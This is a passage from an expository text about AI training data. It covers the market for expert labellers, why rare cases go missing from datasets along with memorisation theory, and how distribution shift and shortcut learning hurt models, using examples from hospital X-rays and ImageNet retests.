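Better models have pushed the price of labels up further. A chatbot that already writes fluent, mostly correct answers gains little from someone who can only judge whether a sentence sounds right. To find its remaining mistakes in a contract or a diagnosis, the developer needs a lawyer or a doctor. The work now often includes writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade an answer. Josh Dzieza described one such project in The Verge and New York magazine in 2026. According to the extract in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, hundreds of people wrote prompts, then the ideal response to each, then a detailed checklist of what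 made that response ideal.

If an expert paid $95 an hour spends five hours writing one prompt with its answer and rubric, the work costs $475, which would buy about 24,000 ImageNet labels at two cents each. The expense makes sense if the rubric can then be used to grade thousands of the model's attempts at the task, which the answer alone would not make possible.

### Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI

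Three American companies are prominent suppliers of this work. Mercor, founded in 2023, began with an AI hiring tool and now recruits professionals to train and test models. Its revenue figure below comes from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), gives its valuation in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Surge AI's figures are from a Forbes profile reposted on Gondola. Scale's revenue is from Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports that Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale for $14 billion, and Scale's valuation is calculated from that price.

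| Company | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024 | about $24 billion, 2025 estimate |
| Scale AI | annual rate of $1 billion, reached in 2025 | about $29 billion, June 2025 |

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which draws on The Information's reporting. After such costs, it kept 27% of revenue in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Surge was profitable and had grown without outside investors when it first sought funding (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

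A few AI developers account for most of this demand. Makers of general-purpose models supplied 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and its largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Losing one customer can therefore hurt a supplier badly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

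Scale had a similar experience when Meta bought its stake and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI and other customers, some of them Meta's competitors, phased out their work with Scale. In July 2025 Scale laid off staff and stopped using 500 of its thousands of contractors. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told employees that the labelling business had hired too many people too quickly, and he also blamed "shifts in market demand", according to OODA Loop, relaying a Bloomberg report. Heath reports that Scale nevertheless had its highest revenue ever that year and signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter. By then it was also selling AI applications to governments and other customers, so not all of that revenue came from labelling.

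### High hourly rates and irregular work

The hourly rates are far above what earlier annotators earned. Mercor paid $95 on average and up to $375 for radiologists, according to Ben's Bites' summary of a Financial Times profile. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) lists lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths among the workers.

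It is hard to estimate income from an hourly rate when the hours are uncertain. The same Financial Times profile put Mercor's payments at about $2 million a day, shared among some 30,000 experts. That is about $67 each per day, or 42 minutes of work at the average rate. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reported that the daily total had passed $4 million by August 2026, still for 30,000 contractors, which roughly doubled the average to about $133. Some people presumably work full days while many others do nothing, but the published figures don't give the spread. Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid" to train models. If 30,000 is the number at work, more than 99% of that network is not working at any one time.

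Workers' accounts describe the irregular hours. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a passage from Dzieza's article in which contractors rejoice at an announcement, made at seven in the evening, that new tasks are coming. One asks in the group chat how long the tasks will last, and another wants to know "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answers, so they exchange advice on staying awake. The worker at the centre of Dzieza's article had lost her previous job to ChatGPT, needed money urgently and wasn't told whose model she was training. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports that other Mercor contractors have complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle".

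Journalists tend to find people with a story to tell, so these accounts don't show how many of the 30,000 feel the same way. Some seem to take it more lightly. Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, told The Wall Street Journal that she jokes with friends about training AI to take her job, according to Futurism. Foody describes this as a new category of work in which people earn money from knowledge that only they have, and he expects AI agents to create more openings for experts. Even if the total number of openings grows, an individual contractor can still go without work for weeks. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates, who depend on these platforms as middlemen even when the rate is $150 an hour or more.

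### Less human labour, or a different kind

Spending on human-made training data has risen. Weinberg reports in *Scale AI’s Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* that Scale's sales nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million in a half-year when language models became popular. Mercor's revenue in the first six months of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, which puts its 2025 revenue at about $360 million.

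The number of hours worked is harder to establish. If $95 was still Mercor's average hourly rate in August 2026, $4 million a day bought about 42,000 hours of work, more than five times the labour that went into the finely labelled Cityscapes images. Over a year, that would come to about 15 million hours, or ten times the labour needed to label a million street scenes in the same detail. Mercor's contractors alone therefore probably work far more hours than people spent on the best-known datasets of the 2010s.

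That doesn't settle whether the industry's total hours have risen. The $95 that buys one hour from a professional would have bought nearly 50 hours from a Kenyan annotator at $2 an hour, so spending could rise steeply while total hours fell. Nobody publishes a count of hours for the industry. The revenues of three American companies also leave out the cheaper labelling that many other firms still buy and the work that AI developers do with their own staff.

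The labour needed for any one ability has fallen much more clearly. A builder who wanted a program to sort film reviews into good and bad once had to collect thousands of labelled reviews. A chatbot can now do the sorting on request. Developers have put the labour saved into harder tasks. In a passage reprinted by Longreads, Dzieza predicts that this will continue. He says the number of data workers may keep rising, but each job will last only until a model can imitate it. He adds that people take years to develop expertise and will sooner or later run out of skills to sell.

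Mercor expects the supply of new tasks to last much longer. Foody notes that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet tested a model, and that every company also has its own systems, policies and standards. By 2030, Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model makers, with the rest from start-ups and large businesses that want models fitted to their own work. It has also bought Deeptune, whose staff spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. For this kind of training, people build the software and define what counts as success, and write fewer of the answers themselves. Foody has an obvious interest in predicting strong demand, but part of his argument does not depend on how capable models become, because a company would still have to supply its own refund policy to even a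 very capable model.

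## Why rare cases go missing from training data

If hairless cats make up one photograph in a thousand, a training set of 8,000 photographs will contain about eight of them. It may well contain no hairless cat in a knitted jumper, none seen from below and none behind a wet window. Each of these cases is rare enough to ignore on its own, but there are so many kinds of rare case that together they make up a noticeable share of what a program in regular use will encounter. A distribution with this pattern is said to have a long tail.

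### The arithmetic of a long tail

In a Zipf distribution, the standard example, the probability of the i-th most common kind of case is proportional to 1/i. The second kind is half as common as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as common. The words of a language roughly follow this pattern. With 50,000 kinds, the most common one makes up 8.8% of all cases and the top thousand make up 66%. The rarest 45,000 kinds each turn up less than once in 50,000 cases, but together they make up a fifth of all cases.

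Suppose that street scenes can contain any of 1,000 unusual events, such as a sofa in the road or a loose horse, and that each has a probability of one in a million per scene. Together they occur in about one scene in a thousand. The chance that a particular event is missing from n independent scenes is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

Suppose there are a thousand kinds of rare event, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given scene. A training set of a million randomly collected scenes would contain, on average, one example of each kind. But each kind has about a 37% chance of being missing, so about 370 would not appear at all, while some others would appear two or three times. Collecting a second million scenes would still leave about 135 unseen.

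A builder who wants ten examples of each event on average needs ten million scenes, and even then about 29 of the events would have fewer than five examples. Only 10,000 of the ten million scenes would show any of the events. Careful labelling took an hour and a half per image for Cityscapes, and at that rate labelling everything would take 1,500 hours for each useful scene. In practice the builder would look for the unusual scenes first, but would need some way of recognising them.

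### An average that looks settled

Rare cases are a bigger problem when some of them do great damage. In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, a book extract in Nautilus, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2017) imagines someone estimating the average of a trillion numbers by sampling. The first ten are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1, with an average of 100. As sampling continues, about one number in a thousand is near a million, which raises the average to about 1,000. After a million numbers, the sampler draws 10 billion, and the average rises to about 10,000. It stays there for the rest of the first billion draws. The next number is 100 trillion, and the average rises to about 100,000.

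In the whole collection, 1,000 numbers are that large, or one in every billion, and they account for nearly all of its true average. A billion draws have a 37% chance of missing all of them, the same chance that a million street scenes will not include a one-in-a-million event.

Levesque then treats each number as the deaths in one simulated year of using a new technology. The technology is meant to solve a problem that kills 36,000 people a year, about as many as died on American roads in 2012. The first billion simulations average 10,000 deaths a year, which would make the technology well worth having, but one more simulation raises the average to 100,000.

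An ordinary test score doesn't jump like this, because each mistake counts only once. But when some mistakes do vastly more harm than others, even a very large sample can give a poor estimate of the expected harm.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of all the kinds that never appeared in it. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing:

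missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of examples and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If one example is removed from the sample, its kind will be missing from the rest only when it appeared exactly once. This is true of N₁ of the n examples, so N₁/n estimates the chance that a new example will be of a kind not yet in the sample.

With a million street scenes, the chance that a particular event appears exactly once is also about 37%. About 370 events therefore appear once, so the estimate is 370 divided by a million, or 0.037%. The true missing mass is the same, since about 370 events never appear and each has a probability of one in a million.

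The Good–Turing estimate gives only the total probability of unseen events. A missing mass of 0.037% could be 370 events at one in a million or a single event at one in 2,700, and the formula doesn't identify the events or measure how much harm they do. The estimate can also be zero when something important is missing. If Levesque's sampler sorts the first billion numbers sampled into small ones, ones near a million and ones near 10 billion, every group has appeared many times and the estimate is zero, yet the numbers still missing account for about nine-tenths of the true average.

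The builder also has to decide what counts as a kind. A million photographs will probably include plenty of dogs, but if each combination of breed, posture and lighting is a separate kind, many kinds will appear only once and the missing mass will be large. The formula also relies on new cases coming from the same distribution as the training data, so a million scenes filmed in summer can give a low estimate that does not hold in snow.

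### Why accurate models memorise single examples

Kinds that appear exactly once are also central to a theorem about memorisation. Large networks usually fit even the odd and wrong labels in their training data. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on long-tailed data a learner has to do this to get close to the best possible accuracy, although machine learning courses generally teach that it is a fault.

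In Feldman's model, the data consist of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species in flight, and all members of a subpopulation have the same label. The model assigns each subpopulation a frequency drawn at random from a list, then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to one. The learning algorithm has access to the list but not to the assigned frequencies.

Suppose that one of n training pictures is the only one from its subpopulation. The subpopulation may have a frequency near 1/n, in which case learning this picture's label can improve accuracy on new pictures by about 1/n. Or it may be far rarer, and the label is then practically useless. A single picture isn't enough to tell which it is, so the learner has to memorise both sorts to benefit from the useful ones. Feldman proved that, on average,

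error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation, and τ₁ is the expected true frequency of a subpopulation with exactly one training example.

Feldman considers a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples. He calculates that about 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only examples from their subpopulations, and that the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen once, τ₁, is about 0.47/n. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of new cases will then come from subpopulations absent from the training data. In a yes/no task with no other clues, even the best learner can only guess at these cases, so its error rate is about 8.5%. A learner that also guesses at new cases from the singletons' subpopulations gets half of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 / 2, or about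 4 percentage points.

The extra error depends on many subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n. If all of them are either common or much rarer than that, fitting the singletons barely reduces error. Memorisation is also unnecessary when the learner can infer a label from other subpopulations. A network that can recognise a hairless cat from what it has learned about furry ones can fit the only hairless cat in the training set without memorising it. Finally, how the learner labels one picture must carry over to the rest of that picture's subpopulation. Feldman proves this for certain linear classifiers and considers it likely for neural networks.

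The same argument applies to labels that may be wrong. When a training example is the only one of its kind, the learner should fit its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. Methods that limit memorisation, for example to protect the privacy of people in the data, therefore lose the most accuracy on rare groups. Feldman cites an experiment on pictures of house numbers in which a privacy method reduced overall accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%.

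In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) extended the result from labels to whole examples. They constructed tasks in which any nearly optimal model must encode almost everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. Their proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent of each other, which they concede is a significant simplification for language or images.

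Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested Feldman's theory by training 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. This let them compare networks that had seen a given picture with those that hadn't, without having to retrain a network many times for each picture left out. About 32% of the pictures were memorised, meaning that including the picture in training raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all the memorised pictures lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

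Feldman and Zhang also looked for test pictures whose correct classification depended on a particular memorised training picture. ImageNet had 1,462 of them, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on just one training picture. In CIFAR-100, the share was 8.9%. When they removed those training pictures from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the test pictures that depended on them fell from 72% to 45%, while accuracy on the rest hardly changed.

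Guessing at random among the 100 classes would be right 1% of the time, so the networks had also learned a good deal about these test pictures from other examples. Part of the effect comes from how people collected the data, because the strongest links almost always joined near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the links were weaker, and these mostly joined pictures that looked alike but came from different series.

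Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that this kind of theory groups unusual but valid examples with noise and wrong labels. A builder wants to keep the valid examples and discard the rest. But Feldman argues that a learner with only one example often cannot separate them, so the builder would need other information, such as a second opinion on the label.

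### Counting concepts in web data

Rare cases also go missing from data that no annotator has to label. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that learn from pictures and their captions on the web. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match each picture with its caption. CLIP can then classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. For example, it can check whether a photograph fits "a photo of a tench" better than "a photo of a goldfish". The other 24 models generate pictures from text. The five training sets ranged from about 3 million to 400 million pairs of pictures and captions.

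Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing test sets and counted how often each occurred in the training data. They searched the captions for the concept's words and used an image-tagging model to detect the concept in the pictures. They counted a picture-caption pair only if they found the concept in both. Checking both was worthwhile because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the picture and caption had no concept in common.

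Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Every tenfold increase in examples therefore added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds ten points, the next ten points require 10,000 examples and the ten after that 100,000. The same pattern held for finding the right picture for a caption and for the quality of generated pictures. It also held for models trained only on artificial pictures and captions, and after the researchers took a collection of 200 million training pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier findings that the frequency of training examples also affects how well language models answer factual questions and do arithmetic.

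More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the datasets relative to their size. Mostly the same concepts were rare in every dataset, so merging several web collections fills fewer gaps than their combined size suggests. The researchers built a test called Let It Wag! from the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

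These results compare different concepts, so they don't prove that rarity causes the errors. A wormsnake is also harder to tell from other small brown snakes than a goldfish is from a tench.

### Tests on later models

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two newer general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL. On a test set with equal numbers of each emotion, both tended to do worse on emotions whose names are rarer in written text, such as contempt and helplessness. Word frequency is only a stand-in for how often each emotion appears in the models' training data, and people may also find contempt harder to recognise than joy.

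CLIP-type models have improved on unusual concepts, but unevenly. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them, released from 2021 to 2025, on 560 concepts that included fictional objects, cultural items and odd viewpoints. On the harder half of the pictures, average recognition was 48% for models from 2022, 41% for those from 2023 and 52% for those from 2025. No model reached 60%. The low scores are probably due in part to how the pictures were chosen. The harder half consists of pictures that an early CLIP model matched poorly with their concept, which would include any that don't show the concept at all. ImageNet-Hard accumulated wrong labels for much the same reason.

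A model can sometimes handle a rare combination without having seen examples of it. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP's success on pictures combining several objects depends predictably on how often each object appears separately in the training data. A model may therefore cope with a sofa in the road if it has seen many sofas and many roads. This helps less when one of the objects is itself rare.

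Other details stay rare in captions however many pictures a developer collects, because people seldom write down where objects are relative to each other or what is absent from the picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested 32 CLIP-type models, trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs, on questions about position, number, negation and time. The models were far less accurate than people, and the trend implied that closing the gap with more data or larger models would take an unmanageable amount of computing. The models did better on counting than on the other skills, and captions also mention numbers more often.

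### Rebalancing the data

One remedy is to give every class about the same number of examples. Rangwani (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* that people often balance datasets such as ImageNet by hand, which is expensive and requires discarding labelled examples of common classes. Balancing also applies only to classes that somebody has named, so a dataset with as many cats as dogs can still have few hairless cats.

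Resampling changes how often the model sees each example during training, and it can work without named classes. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, used a program to group web pictures into clusters of similar ones. Some clusters had more than a million pictures and others fewer than a thousand. A cluster of c pictures then received a share of the training proportional to c^α. Setting α to 1 keeps the original proportions, and setting it to 0 gives every cluster the same share. At 0.2, a cluster that is 1,000 times as large as another gets only about four times as much training. In short training runs, this value worked best:

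| α | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 5.1% |

In longer runs with the same amount of training, resampling raised accuracy from 36.2% to 46.5% on Let It Wag! and from 66.2% to 69.2% on ImageNet. This is better evidence than the comparison between concepts that rarity causes errors, because the test pictures stayed the same and only the training proportions changed.

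Resampling can only repeat pictures that the builder already has, so it can't help with a kind of case that has none. If a kind has two or three pictures, they will probably end up in a large cluster of more common cases, where resampling makes them appear less often in training.

With reweighting, the builder multiplies the loss on rare cases instead of showing them more often. If each of the eight hairless cats among 8,000 photographs counts 100 times, their share of the total weight rises from 0.1% to about 9%. If one of the eight is a mislabelled dog, that mistake also counts 100 times. Rangwani found that training with reweighted losses can also settle at a saddle point for the rare classes, where the loss is lowest in some directions but not in others. The network then does worse on new examples of those classes. A training method that helps the network escape such points improved the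 results significantly. But reweighting has no effect if the training set contains no hairless cats, because there is no loss on them to multiply.

Collecting more examples of a rare kind adds information that neither of these methods can supply. *ViLU* (2025), a paper on predicting when a vision–language model's answer is wrong, compares an error detector trained on general web pictures with one trained on the training pictures from the 12 collections used in the tests. At a true-positive rate of 95%, training on the collections' own pictures lowered the average false-positive rate from 68.6% to 63.1%, although the rate rose on some collections, including one of pets.

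A builder has to know that something exists before collecting examples of it. Udandarao and colleagues could pick out the 290 rarest concepts because they began with a list of 4,029, and their counts could not have revealed a concept missing from that list. Simulating rare events has the same drawback, since somebody has to think of the event first. In the street example, a builder with a million scenes can search for more cases of the 630 or so events that have turned up. Finding the other 370 takes a good guess or more scenes. A second million would reveal about 230 of them, and a third only about 85 more.

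## What happens when inputs differ from the training data

A training set can lack hairless cats by chance, even if its photographs come from the same source as the ones the program will classify later. Often the source changes as well, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a biologist moves a camera to another valley. When the cases in use differ from those in training, researchers call the difference a distribution shift.

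### Three kinds of shift, and categories that are new

The fixed distribution p(x, y) that supervised learning assumes can be written in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often each input turns up, p(y) is how often each label does, and the vertical bar means "given".

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, a cat classifier trained on daytime photographs may have to work at night. A perfect rule for recognising cats would still work, but a trained model approximates that rule only where it had examples, so its predictions at night may be far off.

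The frequencies of the answers can also change. During a flu epidemic, a larger share of patients have flu, although each case looks the same as before. This shift is the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the old and new frequencies can apply the adjustment that earlier lowered the chance of a cat from 90% to 8%.

In the third kind of shift, the right answer for a given input changes. A newsletter that a reader wanted last year may be spam to her now. The old labels are wrong for the new task, and collecting more of them would not help. A system that acts on the world can cause any of the three kinds of shift.

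An input may also belong to a category that is missing from the model's list. Most classifiers calculate a score sₖ for each of K classes and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

These probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of the above". Suppose a wildlife classifier has only the classes coyote, bobcat and deer, and a badger walks past the camera. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the classifier gives "coyote" a probability of 94%. Scores of −4, −7 and −8 would also give 94%, because only the differences between scores matter. The classifier can therefore give "coyote" a high probability even if the badger looks very little like one, as long as it looks even less like a bobcat or a deer.

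ImageNet, for example, has no general class for people. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that researchers testing ImageNet models on video frames showing a person got round this by combining the model's predictions for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver".

A builder can add a class called "other", but its examples cover only the kinds the builder thought of. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) presents the first dataset designed to test animal classifiers in a new region where some of the species are also new. It concludes that the best methods of the time could not handle this.

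### Shortcuts

Suppose a training set has 500 pictures of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape classifies every picture correctly, and so does a rule based only on the ground, so nothing in the training data shows which rule the builder intended.

If the cows in the training photos stand on grass, a classifier can learn to detect the grass instead of the animal, which researchers call shortcut learning. Gradient descent tends to find whichever rule lowers the loss faster. That may well be the rule that looks for grass, because a large green area is easier to detect than the outline of an animal at different sizes and angles. Once this rule has brought the loss close to zero, little error is left to learn the shape from. A test set from the same source won't reveal the problem, since its cows stand on grass too. The model fails only when it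 is given a cow in a different setting, such as a beach.

A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to stop a network from telling cows from camels by the ground they stand on. If 25 of the cows stand on sand and 25 of the camels on grass, the ground still gives the right answer 95% of the time, and a large network can memorise the 50 exceptions. In a new collection where each animal is equally likely to stand on either, the ground gives the right answer half the time.

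*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example of this with images of cows. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

To measure the effect properly, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The dataset had 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and by nine others whose pictures were not in the training data.

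| Pictures | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The overall mix of species was similar at both sets of cameras, so differences in how common each species was probably don't explain the gap. Cropping the images removed most of the background and cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error at new cameras was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. The background is therefore probably only part of the cause. The cameras also differed in other ways, such as their flash and position.

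### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In medicine, the shortcuts a model learns can be hard to notice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

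A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 was itself misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone.

The combined score was higher because the hospital was a strong clue to whether an X-ray was labelled as pneumonia. About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had that label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn this rule, since another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources. It could use the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other parts of the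 image also indicated the hospital.

All three kinds of shift were probably present. The images and the frequency of pneumonia differed between hospitals. The meaning of the label differed too, because Mount Sinai cases were labelled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than for the other hospitals.

To isolate the effect of frequency, Zech and colleagues built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall frequency of pneumonia the same in every group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

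| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on its own test set and the worse it did elsewhere. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the researchers changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The Indiana figures are rough, since that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, so moving a network to a new hospital doesn't always lower its accuracy.

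A model trained and used in one hospital could still learn shortcuts. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Some shortcuts work at every hospital but are still useless. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube in the X-ray because doctors have already treated them, so a network may learn to find the tube. It could then miss a collapsed lung in a new patient who still needs a tube.

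Later work on COVID-19 found similar failures. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports high accuracy on X-rays from sources used in training and poor accuracy on X-rays from other sources. Performance can also fall over time within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on the patient set used to develop it and 0.67 on a set from the same place whose collection ran almost a year longer.

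### Two retests of ImageNet models in 2019

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try hard to keep the distribution the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new test pictures by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, with the same photo site, a similar upload period and the same instructions to annotators. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the original test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and that of the network that had won the 2012 contest fell from 56.5% to 44%.

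With that many pictures, chance could account for only about one point of the drop. Reuse of the old test set, which researchers had relied on for years to choose between models, does not seem to explain the rest. If the newer models had owed their scores to that reuse, they should have gained less on the new pictures, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test. Small choices in how people select pictures can therefore change a score by as much as five years of progress had.

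For *ObjectNet*, also from 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked crowd workers to photograph objects at home with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. A chair might be lying on its side on a bed. The test has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's. On those 113, models trained on ImageNet did 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. Some of this drop came from other things in the picture. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) cites a reanalysis in which showing the models only the object rather than the whole scene improved performance by 20–30%.

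### What broad pretraining changed

CLIP learned from web pictures and their captions, with no training on ImageNet. It was tested on seven collections of shifted pictures, including ObjectNet, sketches and Recht and colleagues' new test set. An ordinary ImageNet model made five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted pictures by up to 75%.

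The variety of CLIP's training data seems to be the main reason for its robustness to shifts in its inputs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes models trained with CLIP's method on ImageNet pictures and their original captions. These models handled shifts no better than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, so learning from captions alone was not enough to improve robustness.

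Further training on narrow data can undo some of the benefit. When CLIP's makers fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly. Accuracy rose noticeably on only one of them, a test set built using ImageNet's procedure. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found a milder effect in a range of CLIP-type models, which remained significantly more robust than ordinary classifiers even after further training on ImageNet.

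Later models have narrowed the gap further. The table compares their accuracy on ImageNet and on the 2019 retest. The last column is the retest score that a model trained on ImageNet would be expected to get, using the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the models of their time (1.11 × the ImageNet score − 20.2). The figures for the first 2025 model come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), and those for the chatbot models from Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*

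| Model | ImageNet | 2019 retest | Expected on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Perception Encoder | 85.4% | 80.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 49.6% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 47.0% | 41.8% |

All five newer models beat the expected score by about 5 to 13 points. The chatbots score lower on ImageNet itself partly because of how researchers test them. Ramachandran and colleagues gave them several pictures at once, and o4-mini did better with fewer. Wrong labels also lower their scores. According to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, correcting the labels raised GPT-4o's score from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best classifier trained on ImageNet stayed at 90%.

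The change on ObjectNet is even larger. Perception Encoder, trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures, scored 88.2% on the 113 shared classes, higher than its score on ImageNet. Unusual backgrounds and viewpoints of common objects no longer lower accuracy as much as they did in 2019. On all 313 classes the score was 79.0%, though some of that drop comes from having more classes to confuse.

### Shifts that more data has not removed

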